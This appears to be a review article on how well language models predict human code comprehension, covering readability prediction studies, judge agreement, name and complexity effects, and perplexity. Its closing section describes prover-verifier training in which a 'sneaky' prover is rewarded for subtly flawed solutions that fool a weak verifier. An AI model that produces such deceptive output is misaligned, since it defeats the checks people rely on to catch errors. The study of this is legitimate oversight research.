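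### Scoring one snippet or comparing two

*Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025, revised August 2026) tested two tasks on 150 Java snippets with 12,540 human measurements. In absolute prediction, a model is given one snippet and predicts the rating people gave it or the score they earned on it. In relative prediction, the model is given two snippets and predicts whether people found the first easier, the second easier, or both equal.

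Fifty of the snippets are Scalabrino and colleagues' Java methods, for which the data include both claimed and tested understanding. The other 100 come from Buse and Weimer's readability study. They are pieces of open-source code about ten lines long, which Buse and Weimer kept simple so that readers needed no context and met no difficult algorithms. Each has 121 student ratings on a five-point scale. Buse and Weimer define readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand", and their data include no test of whether the students understood the code.

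Eight of the ten model types were trained on part of this data. Seven of these used only measurements of the code, such as counts of loops and the length of names, and the eighth, a neural network, also used the code's text. The other two were language models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which were given no examples and were prompted to judge as an average developer would.

De Silva and colleagues scored each model with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer according to how common that answer is. They compared it with the better of two simple baselines, one that always gives the same answer and one that guesses at random in the right proportions:

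relative improvement = (model's F1 − baseline's F1) / baseline's F1

Absolute prediction rarely beat the baselines by much, and the best average improvement was 33.4 percent. Sixteen of the 40 combinations of model type and human measure beat the baseline. Nine of the 16 were for deceptiveness, which records whether people claimed to understand a method and then got a question wrong.

Relative prediction looked far better. Among the trained versions of the models, 96.8 percent beat the baseline, compared with 48 percent for absolute prediction, and the largest improvement was 159.8 percent. Of the 70 combinations of model type and measure, 66 beat the baseline.

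### Why an average is easier to predict than a person

These results are for averages over all the people who read a snippet, which are easier to predict than one person's result. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 percent of programmers would understand method A and 60 percent would understand method B. If one person reads both, and the two results are independent, there is a 32 percent chance (0.8 × 0.4) that they understand only A, a 12 percent chance that they understand only B, and a 56 percent chance of a tie, where they understand both or neither. Someone who knew the true percentages should therefore predict a tie, and would be wrong 44 percent of the time.

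If nine people read each method, more readers understand A than B 76 percent of the time, more understand B 11 percent of the time, and the two methods tie 13 percent of the time. "A is easier" is now a good prediction, even though the code is the same. With 121 readers per method, it would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

The real data follow this pattern. De Silva and colleagues compared pairs of methods by whether developers said they understood them. When both answers came from the same developer, 66.2 percent of pairs tied. Averaging the answers across developers reduced ties to 12.8 percent.

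Predictions for individual developers were correspondingly weaker. The largest improvement over a baseline was 74.7 percent. Relative prediction improved more on its baseline than absolute prediction did in 48 of 70 combinations, but did worse in the other 22. Both language models fell below the baseline on every measure except the number of correct answers.

When the researchers removed details about the developer, such as years of programming experience, from the prompts, most of the language models' answers stayed the same (Cohen's kappa was about 0.86). Rong and colleagues similarly found that role prompts did not reliably bring models closer to people. Neither study offers much help to a reviewer who wants to know whether a change will be hard for a particular colleague.

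### Are the trained models' scores too good?

Part of the gap between the two tasks comes from how the researchers set them up. For absolute prediction, they rounded the average human scores, which gave 87 of the 100 snippets a 3 or a 4 on Buse and Weimer's scale. Rounding gives snippets with averages of 3.49 and 3.51 different labels, but gives snippets with averages of 2.51 and 3.49 the same one. Relative prediction used the unrounded averages, so it kept the differences that rounding removed. A model that predicted the unrounded averages could also rank snippets, and would be a fairer comparison for relative prediction.

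The percentages are also hard to compare because the baselines leave different amounts of room for improvement. With two labels, guessing each label at random as often as it occurs gives a weighted F1 of at least 0.5, so no model can improve on it by more than 100 percent. Three of the four absolute measures had two labels. Relative prediction always has three possible answers, and its lowest baseline was 0.359, which leaves room for an improvement of 179 percent. These limits don't fully explain the difference in results, though. For the readability ratings, absolute prediction had more room to improve, but its best improvement over the baseline was 6.8 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for relative prediction.

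More seriously, some of the scores seem higher than the human data should allow. The best was 0.934, for predicting which of two methods had more readers who answered all three questions correctly. Each method had only eight or nine readers. In about a third of the pairs, the two averages differed by roughly one reader's result, and in another fifth they were equal. A one-reader difference is largely luck, as in the example with A and B, so it is hard to see how a model given only the code could get nearly all of these pairs right.

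Such scores would be easy to reach if training and test pairs shared snippets. A model that had learned that people did better on A than on B, and better on B than on C, could predict that A is easier than C from those results alone. In the revised paper, De Silva and colleagues write that they first divided the snippets into training and test sets, then formed pairs only within each set, which would rule this out. Yet the F1 scores for six of the model types are identical to three decimal places in the 2025 version and the revision. Either the split was in place from the start or nobody reran those models after changing it. The published code and data should show which.

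The pairs may also have been too easy. Fifty methods make 2,500 ordered pairs only if each method is also paired with itself, and any model can see that two identical snippets tie. These self-pairs are 2 percent of all pairs, but if each of ten test sets held five methods, they would be 5 of the 25 pairs in each set, or 20 percent.

Relative prediction may still be the better approach, but these results need confirming on new code, where older readability models did badly. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), none of the existing models correlated significantly with people's ratings. The raters also did not agree consistently with each other, even after the researchers had led them through specific aspects of readability.

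Other evidence for absolute prediction is more favourable. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 360 snippets that people had labelled as readable or not. It labelled up to 77.5 percent of held-out snippets correctly, with an AUC of 0.838. They then used it in place of human ratings to compare model-written with human-written Python on 2,735 tasks, and concluded that the two are about equally readable. That conclusion depends on the classifier working as well on the new code as on the old, which earlier models failed to do.

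### Language models that had no training data

GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder could not have learned anyone's scores from the training pairs, because they had none. Their results are lower and easier to believe. The table gives the weighted F1 for relative prediction of the averages:

| What people did | Best baseline | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers | 0.440 | 0.558 | 0.494 | 0.886 |
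| Answered at least two of three correctly | 0.406 | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.876 |
| Answered all three correctly | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.934 |
| Claimed to understand | 0.396 | 0.564 | 0.489 | 0.859 |
| Rated readability | 0.487 | 0.511 | 0.436 | 0.897 |

Both models beat the baseline by the most when predicting which method more people claimed to understand. They did somewhat worse at predicting tested understanding, and barely beat the baseline when that meant answering all three questions correctly.

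The readability row is the most surprising. Each snippet has 121 ratings, so the averages are very stable, and noise in the human data probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's small margin or Qwen's score below the baseline. One possible reason is that only 1.4 percent of these pairs tie, so a model that often answered "equal" would lose points even if it ranked the remaining pairs well. The snippets were also short and simple by design, which gives a model less to base its judgment on.

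Both models fell more than 20 percent below the baseline on deceptiveness. De Silva and colleagues suspected that the models respond to whatever makes code look understandable. They examined 731 pairs in which people more often claimed to understand one method but were also more often deceived by it, and showed the models each pair in both orders. The models were wrong about 66 percent of the time in one order and 77 percent in the other.

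That supports the researchers' suspicion, but it has another explanation. A reader who gives up on a method cannot count as deceived. If everyone gives up, the method gets the lowest possible deceptiveness score, so the scoring treats it as the easiest to understand. A model could therefore be marked wrong for correctly picking the harder method.

The gap between 66 and 77 percent is evidence that the models' choices also depended partly on which snippet came first. A consistent judge would pick the same snippet in either order, so its error rate would stay the same. Anyone who uses a model to compare snippets should ask in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie.

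The language models did even worse at absolute prediction. On the readability ratings, GPT-5.4 fell 6 percent below the baseline and Qwen 42 percent. On the number of correct answers, both fell almost 80 percent below it. But on that measure, the absolute task required the models to answer the comprehension questions themselves, while the relative task only required them to say which method was easier. The better results on the relative task therefore don't show that comparing works better than rating.

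Developers seem to want comparisons. In a survey of 38 practitioners, De Silva and colleagues found that 21 would prefer a relative prediction when restructuring code and six would prefer an absolute one. But the experiment never paired two versions of the same code, which is what a developer would want to compare. A judge that can tell different methods apart may still miss the effect of a small rewrite.

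### How much agreement can a judge reach?

When people disagree about a snippet, a model judge may score poorly more because of their disagreement than because of its own errors. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by comparing model judges with individual human raters. They reanalysed data from earlier studies of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and readability.

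The readability ratings come from *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, which Scalabrino and colleagues published in 2018, separately from their test of the 50 methods. Nine computer science students rated each of 124 Java snippets from 1 to 5. The model's ratings come from *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Ouédraogo and colleagues. Of the four commercial models they tested, Mistral Large gave the ratings that agreed most with people's.

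He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students agreed with one another only slightly, at 0.23. Mistral Large's agreement with the students' median rating was 0.28, so it might appear to do better than a person.

The comparison is unfair because the median of nine ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. To get a comparable human baseline, He and colleagues compared each student's ratings with the median of the other eight students' ratings. This baseline was 0.40. They also grouped the snippets by consensus: high if at least five students gave exactly the median rating, partial if three or four did, and low if fewer than three did.

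| Consensus | Snippets | Students with one another | One student with the others' median | Mistral Large with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Partial | 56 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Low | 9 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| All | 124 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Across all the snippets, the difference between the model and a student could be due to chance. On the high-consensus snippets the difference was significant, but part of it came from how the snippets were grouped. A student's own rating helped put a snippet in the high-consensus group, which guarantees some agreement with the other students. When He and colleagues grouped the snippets using only the other eight students' ratings, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

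On items that raters disagree about, the same effect is reversed and can make a model look better than people. GPT-4-turbo appeared far ahead of the human baseline on code summaries whose raters all disagreed. But a human rater put in the model's place, whose ratings were not used to select the summaries, had a lead of about the same size. Mistral Large's apparent lead on the low-consensus snippets is therefore not evidence that it is good at hard cases, and there are only nine such snippets.

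Disagreement among the students probably accounts for only part of Mistral Large's low score. Its alpha was 0.11 with a typical student and 0.28 with the median. If any two students' ratings had a correlation of 0.2, a judge that gave each snippet exactly the average student's rating would have a correlation of √0.2, or 0.45, with one student and 0.83 with the average of nine. The comparison is rough because alpha, unlike correlation, also penalises a judge that is always more generous than the others.

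Newer models did no better by this measure. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas between 0.17 and 0.19, significantly below the human baseline. Two systems that combine several ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did much better. CodeVisionary, in which several copies of the model discuss their scores, reached 0.52, and SE-Jury, which merges the results of different judging strategies, reached 0.46. Combining ratings may help because individual quirks cancel out, as they do in a panel of people. However, neither system was consistently better on the other two tasks.

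### A score above the human level

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that compares a judge with individual ratings instead of their median. For one snippet it is

(random distance − judge's distance) / (random distance − human distance)

Each distance is an average difference from the human ratings. The random distance is for ratings drawn at random in the proportions people used, and the human distance is between one person's ratings and another's. A score of 0 means the model does no better than random, and 1 means its ratings are as close to people's ratings as those are to one another. The full score gives more weight to snippets on which people agree.

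Suppose three people rate a snippet 4, 4 and 3, and all five ratings are equally common overall. The random distance is 1.33 and the human distance is 0.67. A judge who answers 4 is 0.33 away on average, so it scores (1.33 − 0.33) / (1.33 − 0.67), or 1.5. The judge can get this score without understanding the snippet better than the three people, because the most common answer is closer to their ratings, on average, than the ratings are to each other.

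On this scale, CodeVisionary scored 1.13, GPT-5.4-mini alone 0.99, the three newer models 0.85 to 0.88, and Mistral Large 0.82. Mistral Large is slightly behind the newer models on this measure but ahead of them on the other. The six small open models scored lowest, from 0.61 to 0.79. The uncertainty is too large to rank them reliably, but there is no sign that weaker models' ratings are closer to people's.

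The students disagreed so much that these data can hardly be used to tell good judges from bad ones. On average, a random scorer's rating would be at most about 19 percent further from a student's rating than another student's rating is. Part of that disagreement must be about what makes code readable. Collecting more ratings would make the average more stable but would not remove this disagreement, and a developer who disagrees with the average would still find a judge that matches it wrong.

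### Changing names, comments and style

Agreement with ratings doesn't show which features of the code a model responds to. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, tested this by changing one feature at a time. They took 12 Java classes from the language's own libraries and demonstration programs and made three altered versions of each. They removed the comments in one, renamed the variables and methods after vegetables and spices (such as `potato` and `parsley`) in another, and fixed the style and maintenance problems flagged by SonarQube, a code-checking tool, in the third.

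Nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, each rated the readability of every version ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average change across the 12 classes for four of the models and for an automatic readability classifier that Scalabrino and colleagues trained on human ratings.

| Judge | Comments removed | Confusing names | Flagged problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4% | −54% | +1% |
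| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2% | −34% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −1% | −12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9% | −11% | +2% |
| Automatic classifier | −13% | −3% | 0% |

All nine language models gave the code lower ratings when it had confusing names, and their explanations suggest that they detected the problem. Complaints about poor names rose from 4 for the original code to 890 for the code with confusing names. SonarQube reported no change. The classifier's output barely changed because it checks whether names are dictionary words and whether parts of the code share vocabulary, and vegetable names pass both checks.

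The size of the drop depended heavily on the model. The new names did modest harm according to GPT-4o's ratings, but made most of the classes unreadable according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Ratings from different models are evidently not on the same scale, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

Each model rated each version of each class ten times, and in about 89 percent of cases all ten ratings were identical. The drops for names are therefore unlikely to be random variation, but this consistency doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

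Simões and Venson checked the models against the classifier. On the original code, the answers were again constant. The classifier and all nine models labelled all 12 classes readable, so every model had an F1 of 100 percent. After the renaming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 fell to 28 percent because it labelled most of the classes unreadable, while the classifier still labelled nearly all of them readable. Claude's lower score probably reflects better judgment of the renamed code.

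The experiment didn't have people rate or read the altered classes, so it can't show whether the models' ratings moved by the right amount. Earlier experiments suggest that the right amount depends on whether the comparison is with people's ratings, speed or accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, replacing names slowed students down but hardly reduced their accuracy, so a 54 percent drop in rating might be a reasonable estimate of extra effort but far too large for mistakes. If comments affect ratings more than comprehension, as Börstler and Paech found, the models' small reactions to missing comments might match people's understanding better than their ratings.

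Vegetable names are also an easy test. A reader can tell at once that the name `potato` doesn't describe what a method does, and will study the code instead. A judge that rewards sensible-looking names could still give a high rating to a function with a misleading name, like Hansen and colleagues' `twice`. *Back to the Future* compares predictions with human ratings and also checks that the predictions fall when someone deliberately makes Java or Python code less readable. Adding plausible but wrong names, and asking people what the code does, would test whether a high rating means that people can understand the code.

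## Where model errors and human difficulty separate

A model's failures can stand in for people's only if both occur on the same code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) studied what predicts the model's failures. They took Python programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions from online programming sites, and ran them on generated inputs. They then gave a model a program, an input and an output, and asked it whether the program would produce that output. The wrong outputs came from the same program run on a different input, so they looked plausible.

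Model accuracy on 12,563 test cases ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 96 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. For the five models that did clearly better than chance, the researchers tried to predict which cases each one would get right.

### Two predictors of a model's mistakes

The first predictor used about 300 features computed without running the code. They include counts of characters, loops and branches, the shape of the syntax tree, the low-level instructions that Python compiles the code into, and the lengths of the input and output. A classifier made of many small decision trees learned from 80 percent of the cases and predicted the rest. Its average AUC was 0.55 with all the features, and 0.63 after the researchers kept only the most useful ones, about 17 per model. The researchers seem to have picked these features using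 the same cases on which they measured the AUC, so even 0.63 may be too high.

The surviving features were most often related to code length, and models did somewhat worse on longer programs. Beyond that, the models had little in common. The best features for one model were token counts, while those for GPT-OSS-120B were instruction frequencies and the density of the program's graph.

The second predictor, which the researchers call a shadow model, used no hand-made features. They trained UniXcoder, a small neural network for code, to predict from the program, input and output whether the target model would judge the case correctly. The shadow model's average AUC was 0.86.

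Mächtle and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusions that models' comprehension diverges from human reasoning about code and that the shadow model found "non-human signals". They call the features human-centric, but similar metrics also predicted people's understanding of the 50 Java methods poorly, with AUCs no higher than 0.72. No humans took the test on the CodeNet programs, so nobody knows whether people would have failed on the same cases.

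The task also limited how well the first predictor could perform. The published accuracies match the results table only if it swaps precision and recall for the models that answered from a prompt. If so, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 51 percent of the correct outputs but rejected 96 percent of the wrong ones, so its success depended heavily on whether the output was correct, which measurements of the code can't reveal. Suppose a model rejects every wrong output and accepts the correct ones for half of the programs. A metric that identified those programs perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.83.

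The shadow model could partly work out whether the output was correct. When the researchers trained UniXcoder on the original task, it judged 82 percent of cases correctly. A predictor given only the correctness of each output would have an AUC of about 0.79 for Llama 3.3. Much of the shadow model's advantage may therefore come from solving the task rather than from detecting some property of code that causes errors for models but not people.

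### A study in which complexity predicts errors

In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) found a stronger link between code complexity and model errors. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama-7B for the exact output of 300 short Python functions, with no written reasoning. They sorted the functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting. Accuracy fell from 94 percent in the low band to 53 percent in the high band for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and from 87 to 47 percent for CodeLlama. Each of four complexity metrics correlated with correctness at between −0.33 and −0.43, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

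The functions came from five benchmarks, and every function in the high band came from the two hardest, LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard. Those problems may be difficult for reasons other than branching, such as an unusual algorithm. The published totals make it possible to separate the two influences to some extent:

| Benchmarks | Complexity | Functions | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
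| Three easier ones | Low | 108 | 94% | 87% |
| Three easier ones | Medium | 98 | 81% | 73% |
| Two harder ones | Medium | 22 | 77% | 50% |
| Two harder ones | High | 72 | 53% | 47% |

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, accuracy falls with complexity within each group of benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark makes little difference at medium complexity. For CodeLlama, accuracy barely falls from medium to high complexity within the harder benchmarks, but medium-complexity functions from those benchmarks are much harder than those from the others. Sampling therefore explains part of the result but probably not all. With only 22 functions in one cell, the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

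Length remains a possible confounder. Esfahani and colleagues report a regression in which all four metrics matter at once. One of them, Halstead volume, grows with the number of operators and operands, so it roughly tracks length. But the coefficients look too large for a joint model. Together, they imply that DeepSeek-Coder-V2's odds of a correct answer are about 50 times higher for a function with the average metrics of its successes than for one with the average metrics of its failures, yet the odds in the medium and high bands differ by a factor of less than four. The coefficients may come from separate regressions, in which case none of them controls for length.

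The two studies' results differ less than their abstracts suggest, since models failed more on longer or more complex code in both. The strength of this relationship differs partly because one task required an exact output, so models could not mostly answer "no", and partly because one sample combined easy and hard benchmarks.

It is less certain whether complexity matters beyond length. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, found no consistent correlation between classical metrics and model performance once they controlled for length. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) reports that models fail more often at translating Python into a formal specification when the program has more branches, deeper loops or more variables, but it examines each metric separately. For software that calls language models,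 *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports that 42 of 52 candidate metrics added nothing beyond code size.

### Adding code that does nothing

Adding lines that have no effect tests length more directly. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this as a control in a study of names, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They showed models a function and a short description and asked whether the two matched. Inserting a small block of dead code reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78 to 64 percent, but Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini each lost less than one percentage point.

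So a few extra lines aren't enough to confuse most of these models, and length probably hurts them in ordinary programs because the extra lines add computation. The students in Langhout and Aniche's experiment also coped well with dead or repeated code. Neither experiment tested hundreds of added lines, which might tire a person long before they affected a model.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study of students, the effect of length seemed to depend on how the code was obfuscated. Accuracy generally fell as programs got longer, most steeply when the researchers had scrambled the control flow, but it rose when they had made the names uninformative. They suggest that a longer function gives readers more structure to work out its purpose from. The study used only 20 programs, all under 15 lines before obfuscation, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

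### Names that point to another function

The main experiment by Shen and colleagues changed only the names. One version of each function had placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`. Another took its names from an unrelated function, so that together they told a coherent but false story. The researchers then asked models to choose between the correct description and the description of the function that had supplied the names:

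| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Another function's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Removing the names did not hurt the three better models, so they could match the code to its description from structure alone. When the code was given another function's names, they chose the wrong description in about a quarter of cases. Their one-sentence summaries also became more like descriptions of the other function, though they stayed closer to the real one. Neither changing the prompts nor fine-tuning the models removed the effect.

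The researchers call this reliance on names disproportionate, but they tested no people for comparison. Human readers also follow false names, as many did with Hansen and colleagues' `add_1` and `twice`. People might do as badly as the models when every name in a function is misleading in the same way.

The effect also depends on the question. When Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type, which the surrounding code determined, a misleading name changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. However, they renamed only that variable, so this was a much milder change.

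*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found larger losses from removing names. GPT-4o's scores for summarising whole classes fell from 87 to 59 out of 100. Given a Minesweeper game with the names removed, the model described line by line how a grid was updated and never mentioned the game. Its scores for summarising competitive-programming solutions fell only from 73 to 70, probably because most of the original names were one or two letters long.

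Removing names also reduced accuracy at predicting outputs, from 86 to 76 percent on the classes and from 85 to 71 percent on the competition code. Names don't affect what these programs compute, so Le, Pham and colleagues suspect that models use them to recall solutions from their training data. That is plausible for public benchmarks, but names also help a reader keep track of values, and a model may confuse `var1` with `var2` without having memorised anything.

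Newer models can also be misled. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a case study in which Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from an obfuscated program but kept names that were plausible and wrong. A person relying on the reconstructed code would see the same misleading names.

### Twenty programs read by students and models

The most direct comparison uses 20 programs that Nguyen and colleagues gave to 50 students. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen later gave the same programs to seven small models. The table compares the percentage of outputs the students predicted correctly with the percentage for the most accurate model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before answering.

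| Version | Students, JavaScript | Model, JavaScript | Students, Python | Model, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 58 | 38 | 70 |
| Uninformative names | 21 | 58 | 53 | 70 |
| Misleading names | 26 | 38 | 50 | 65 |
| Scrambled control flow | 26 | 45 | 43 | 69 |
| Scrambled, uninformative names | 16 | 46 | 48 | 67 |

In JavaScript, uninformative names halved the students' accuracy but left the model's unchanged. This is the clearest separation in the data. Each version had 47 to 67 student answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, though making eight such comparisons raises the odds of a chance finding. Misleading names and scrambled control flow hurt both the students and the model. In Python, the students did better on every altered version than on the original, while the model did not improve on any.

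On average across the two languages, however, misleading names lowered the model's score by 12 percentage points and the students' by only two. But the students' figure is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, so the true effects could be equal.

Le and colleagues emphasise that the most experienced students scored higher on code with misleading names (56 percent) than on the original code (40 percent), and that no model reproduced this gain. They take it as a sign that experts rely on structure instead of names. The percentages match 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, so the gain could easily be chance and is too weak to establish a human strength that models lack.

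Differences in effort may be more informative. When names were misleading, students who answered correctly took longer than those who answered wrongly, whereas on most other versions they were faster. Nguyen and colleagues think the slower students stopped trusting the names and traced the code. When the models answered correctly on a larger set of programs, they wrote about the same amount of reasoning whether the names were misleading or merely uninformative, so there is no sign that misleading names led them to write more reasoning.

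Models also had little trouble with an extra demand on memory. Le and colleagues asked them to remember an unrelated key while they worked out the output, and this barely affected their accuracy, since models can look back at everything they have written. But forcing them to answer in few tokens made the best reasoning models much worse, because they need room to write out their work.

### Model attention and programmers' gaze

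Researchers have also compared attention in models and people. In a transformer, an attention weight is a number that sets how much one token contributes to the processing of another. A large weight does not necessarily mark difficult code, so treating these weights as equivalent to a person's gaze may be misleading.

An early comparison, *Follow-up Attention* (2022), recorded 92 eye-tracking sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about Python, C++ and C# code. It tested ten ways of processing the models' attention weights. One, designed for the purpose, predicted quite well which line the developers would look at next. This shows that attention contains information about how the parts of a program relate, but with ten candidates the best match may be partly luck. The models of that time were also much weaker than today's.

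Since then, according to Su and McMillan, researchers have mostly used eye-tracking recordings to train models. *EyeMulator* (2025) uses recordings in which programmers' eyes move repeatedly between declarations, parameters and conditions instead of reading evenly, and trains code models to give weight to the same patterns. *EyeLayer* (2026) also builds human gaze into a model that summarises code. These projects test whether gaze data makes models more useful, not whether models trained without it already read code as people do.

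Even if a model's attention perfectly matched where people look, we would learn little about difficulty. *EyeLayer* treats the time that people's eyes rest on a word as a reliable sign of effort, an idea from research on prose. In code, people also look longer at names than at keywords, whether or not they misunderstand the names. A model could attend to `V1++` when a programmer looks at it and still compute the right value when the programmer computes the wrong one.

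### Machine-written code and its low perplexity

Another problem arises when a model wrote the code being read. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that models wrote from the same descriptions. To measure predictability, they trained a separate n-gram model on each author's code and tested it on more code by the same author.

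The results were mixed when the names were left in. DeepSeek-Coder's Python was the most predictable, at 4.3 bits per token, compared with 5.1 for human Python. ChatGPT's Python was the least predictable, at 5.3, because its names were so varied. When the researchers replaced names and literal values with general labels, human code was the least predictable in all three languages. In Python, it averaged about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the models' code.

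N-gram models trained on human code predicted machine-written code fairly well, but models trained on machine-written code predicted human code badly. In Python, the models trained on machine-written code had a perplexity of 88 or 89 on human code, while the one trained on ChatGPT's code had a perplexity of 38 on code ChatGPT wrote.

This makes it risky to use perplexity as a proxy for human difficulty. Suppose a team sends the changes with the highest perplexity to its most careful reviewers. If structure drives the score, those reviewers will tend not to get machine-written changes, even ones that people find hard. The method that Abdelsalam and colleagues used to find confusing code would be especially prone to this bias, because it ignores perplexity peaks on names, and names made some of the machine-written code look unpredictable. The bias could grow as more machine-written code enters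 the training data of the models that compute perplexity.

Low perplexity might still correctly indicate that this code is easy for people to understand, since the models' functions had fewer branches and about half as many lines as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the functions are shorter partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases, which would make them easier to read but worse. Model-written code isn't always simpler, though. In *code_transformed* (2025), which used programming problems instead of functions from real projects, the models' Python was more complex than people's, while their C and C++ were mostly simpler.

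Some machine-written code could puzzle a reader even though it is predictable. A checking tool found about 213,000 unused parameters in the Python that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote, compared with 27,000 in the human versions of the same functions. The prompt included the parameter list, so the model's code left some of the inputs it was given unused. The rest of the code may look unsurprising, but a reviewer has to work out whether the omission is a mistake. No people read these functions, so the size of the risk is unknown. To measure it, people would have to answer questions about machine-written and human-written functions with the same perplexity.

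### Effects on people and models compared

| Feature of the code | Effect on people | Effect on models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative names | Slower; less accurate in JavaScript but not in Python | Worse summaries; output prediction suffers in GPT-4o-era tests but not in the best small reasoning model | Moderate: one small direct comparison |
| Misleading names | Errors when the names fit the code; random ones mainly cost time | Answers drift towards the names' meaning | Good for models, mixed for people |
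| Scrambled control flow | Slower; probably less accurate | Less accurate, especially in JavaScript | Moderate: the same 20 programs |
| Greater length | Conflicting results | More errors on longer programs, but little harm from a few idle lines | Weak: length and complexity rise together |
| More branches and nesting | Longer times; little clear effect on correctness | More errors, with some of the link due to harder benchmarks | Moderate for people's times, weak for models |
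| Post-increment (`V1++`) | Many more errors | Few extra errors | Good for people, weak for models |
| Machine-written structure | Not tested | More predictable to n-gram models once names are masked | Good for n-gram models, none for people |

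## Training a model to satisfy a weak checker

A proxy that matches people on existing code may stop matching them once a developer trains a model to score well on it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, then measured whether people could check them more easily too.

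The experiments used solutions to grade-school maths problems, not code. The paper uses an efficient but unreadable sorting program to illustrate its concern, but leaves experiments on code to later work. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and are now far out of date, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) defines a legible solution as one a reader can follow well enough to spot any errors. It found that training a model for correct answers alone can make its solutions less legible. The solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

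### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and another (the verifier) scores how likely they are to be correct. The training aims for two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to get wrong solutions accepted.

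Kirchner and colleagues trained the two models in alternating rounds:

1. The prover writes solutions, and a program marks each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer.
2. The verifier learns from these examples to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover writes new solutions in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
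4. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it scores highly.
5. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

The most successful reward depended on s, a solution's verifier score minus the average score in its batch:

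- If s is above zero and the solution fits the role, the reward is s.
- If s is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −s.
- Otherwise, the reward is −1.

Suppose the helpful prover writes a correct solution with s = 1.5, a wrong one with s = 0.5, and a correct one with s = −0.5. Their rewards are 1.5, −0.5 and −1, so the correct solution with a poor score gets a lower reward than the wrong one with a fairly good score.

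A reward that put correctness first worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking any maths. Kirchner and colleagues think this stopped the verifier from learning much about correctness. A code verifier could similarly rely on style if, for example, correct programs tended to have more comments.

With the better reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round before its wrong solutions scored as highly as correct ones. Its mistakes also became subtler. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the task is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but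 the solution uses the wrong number from the question to find Shawna's age.

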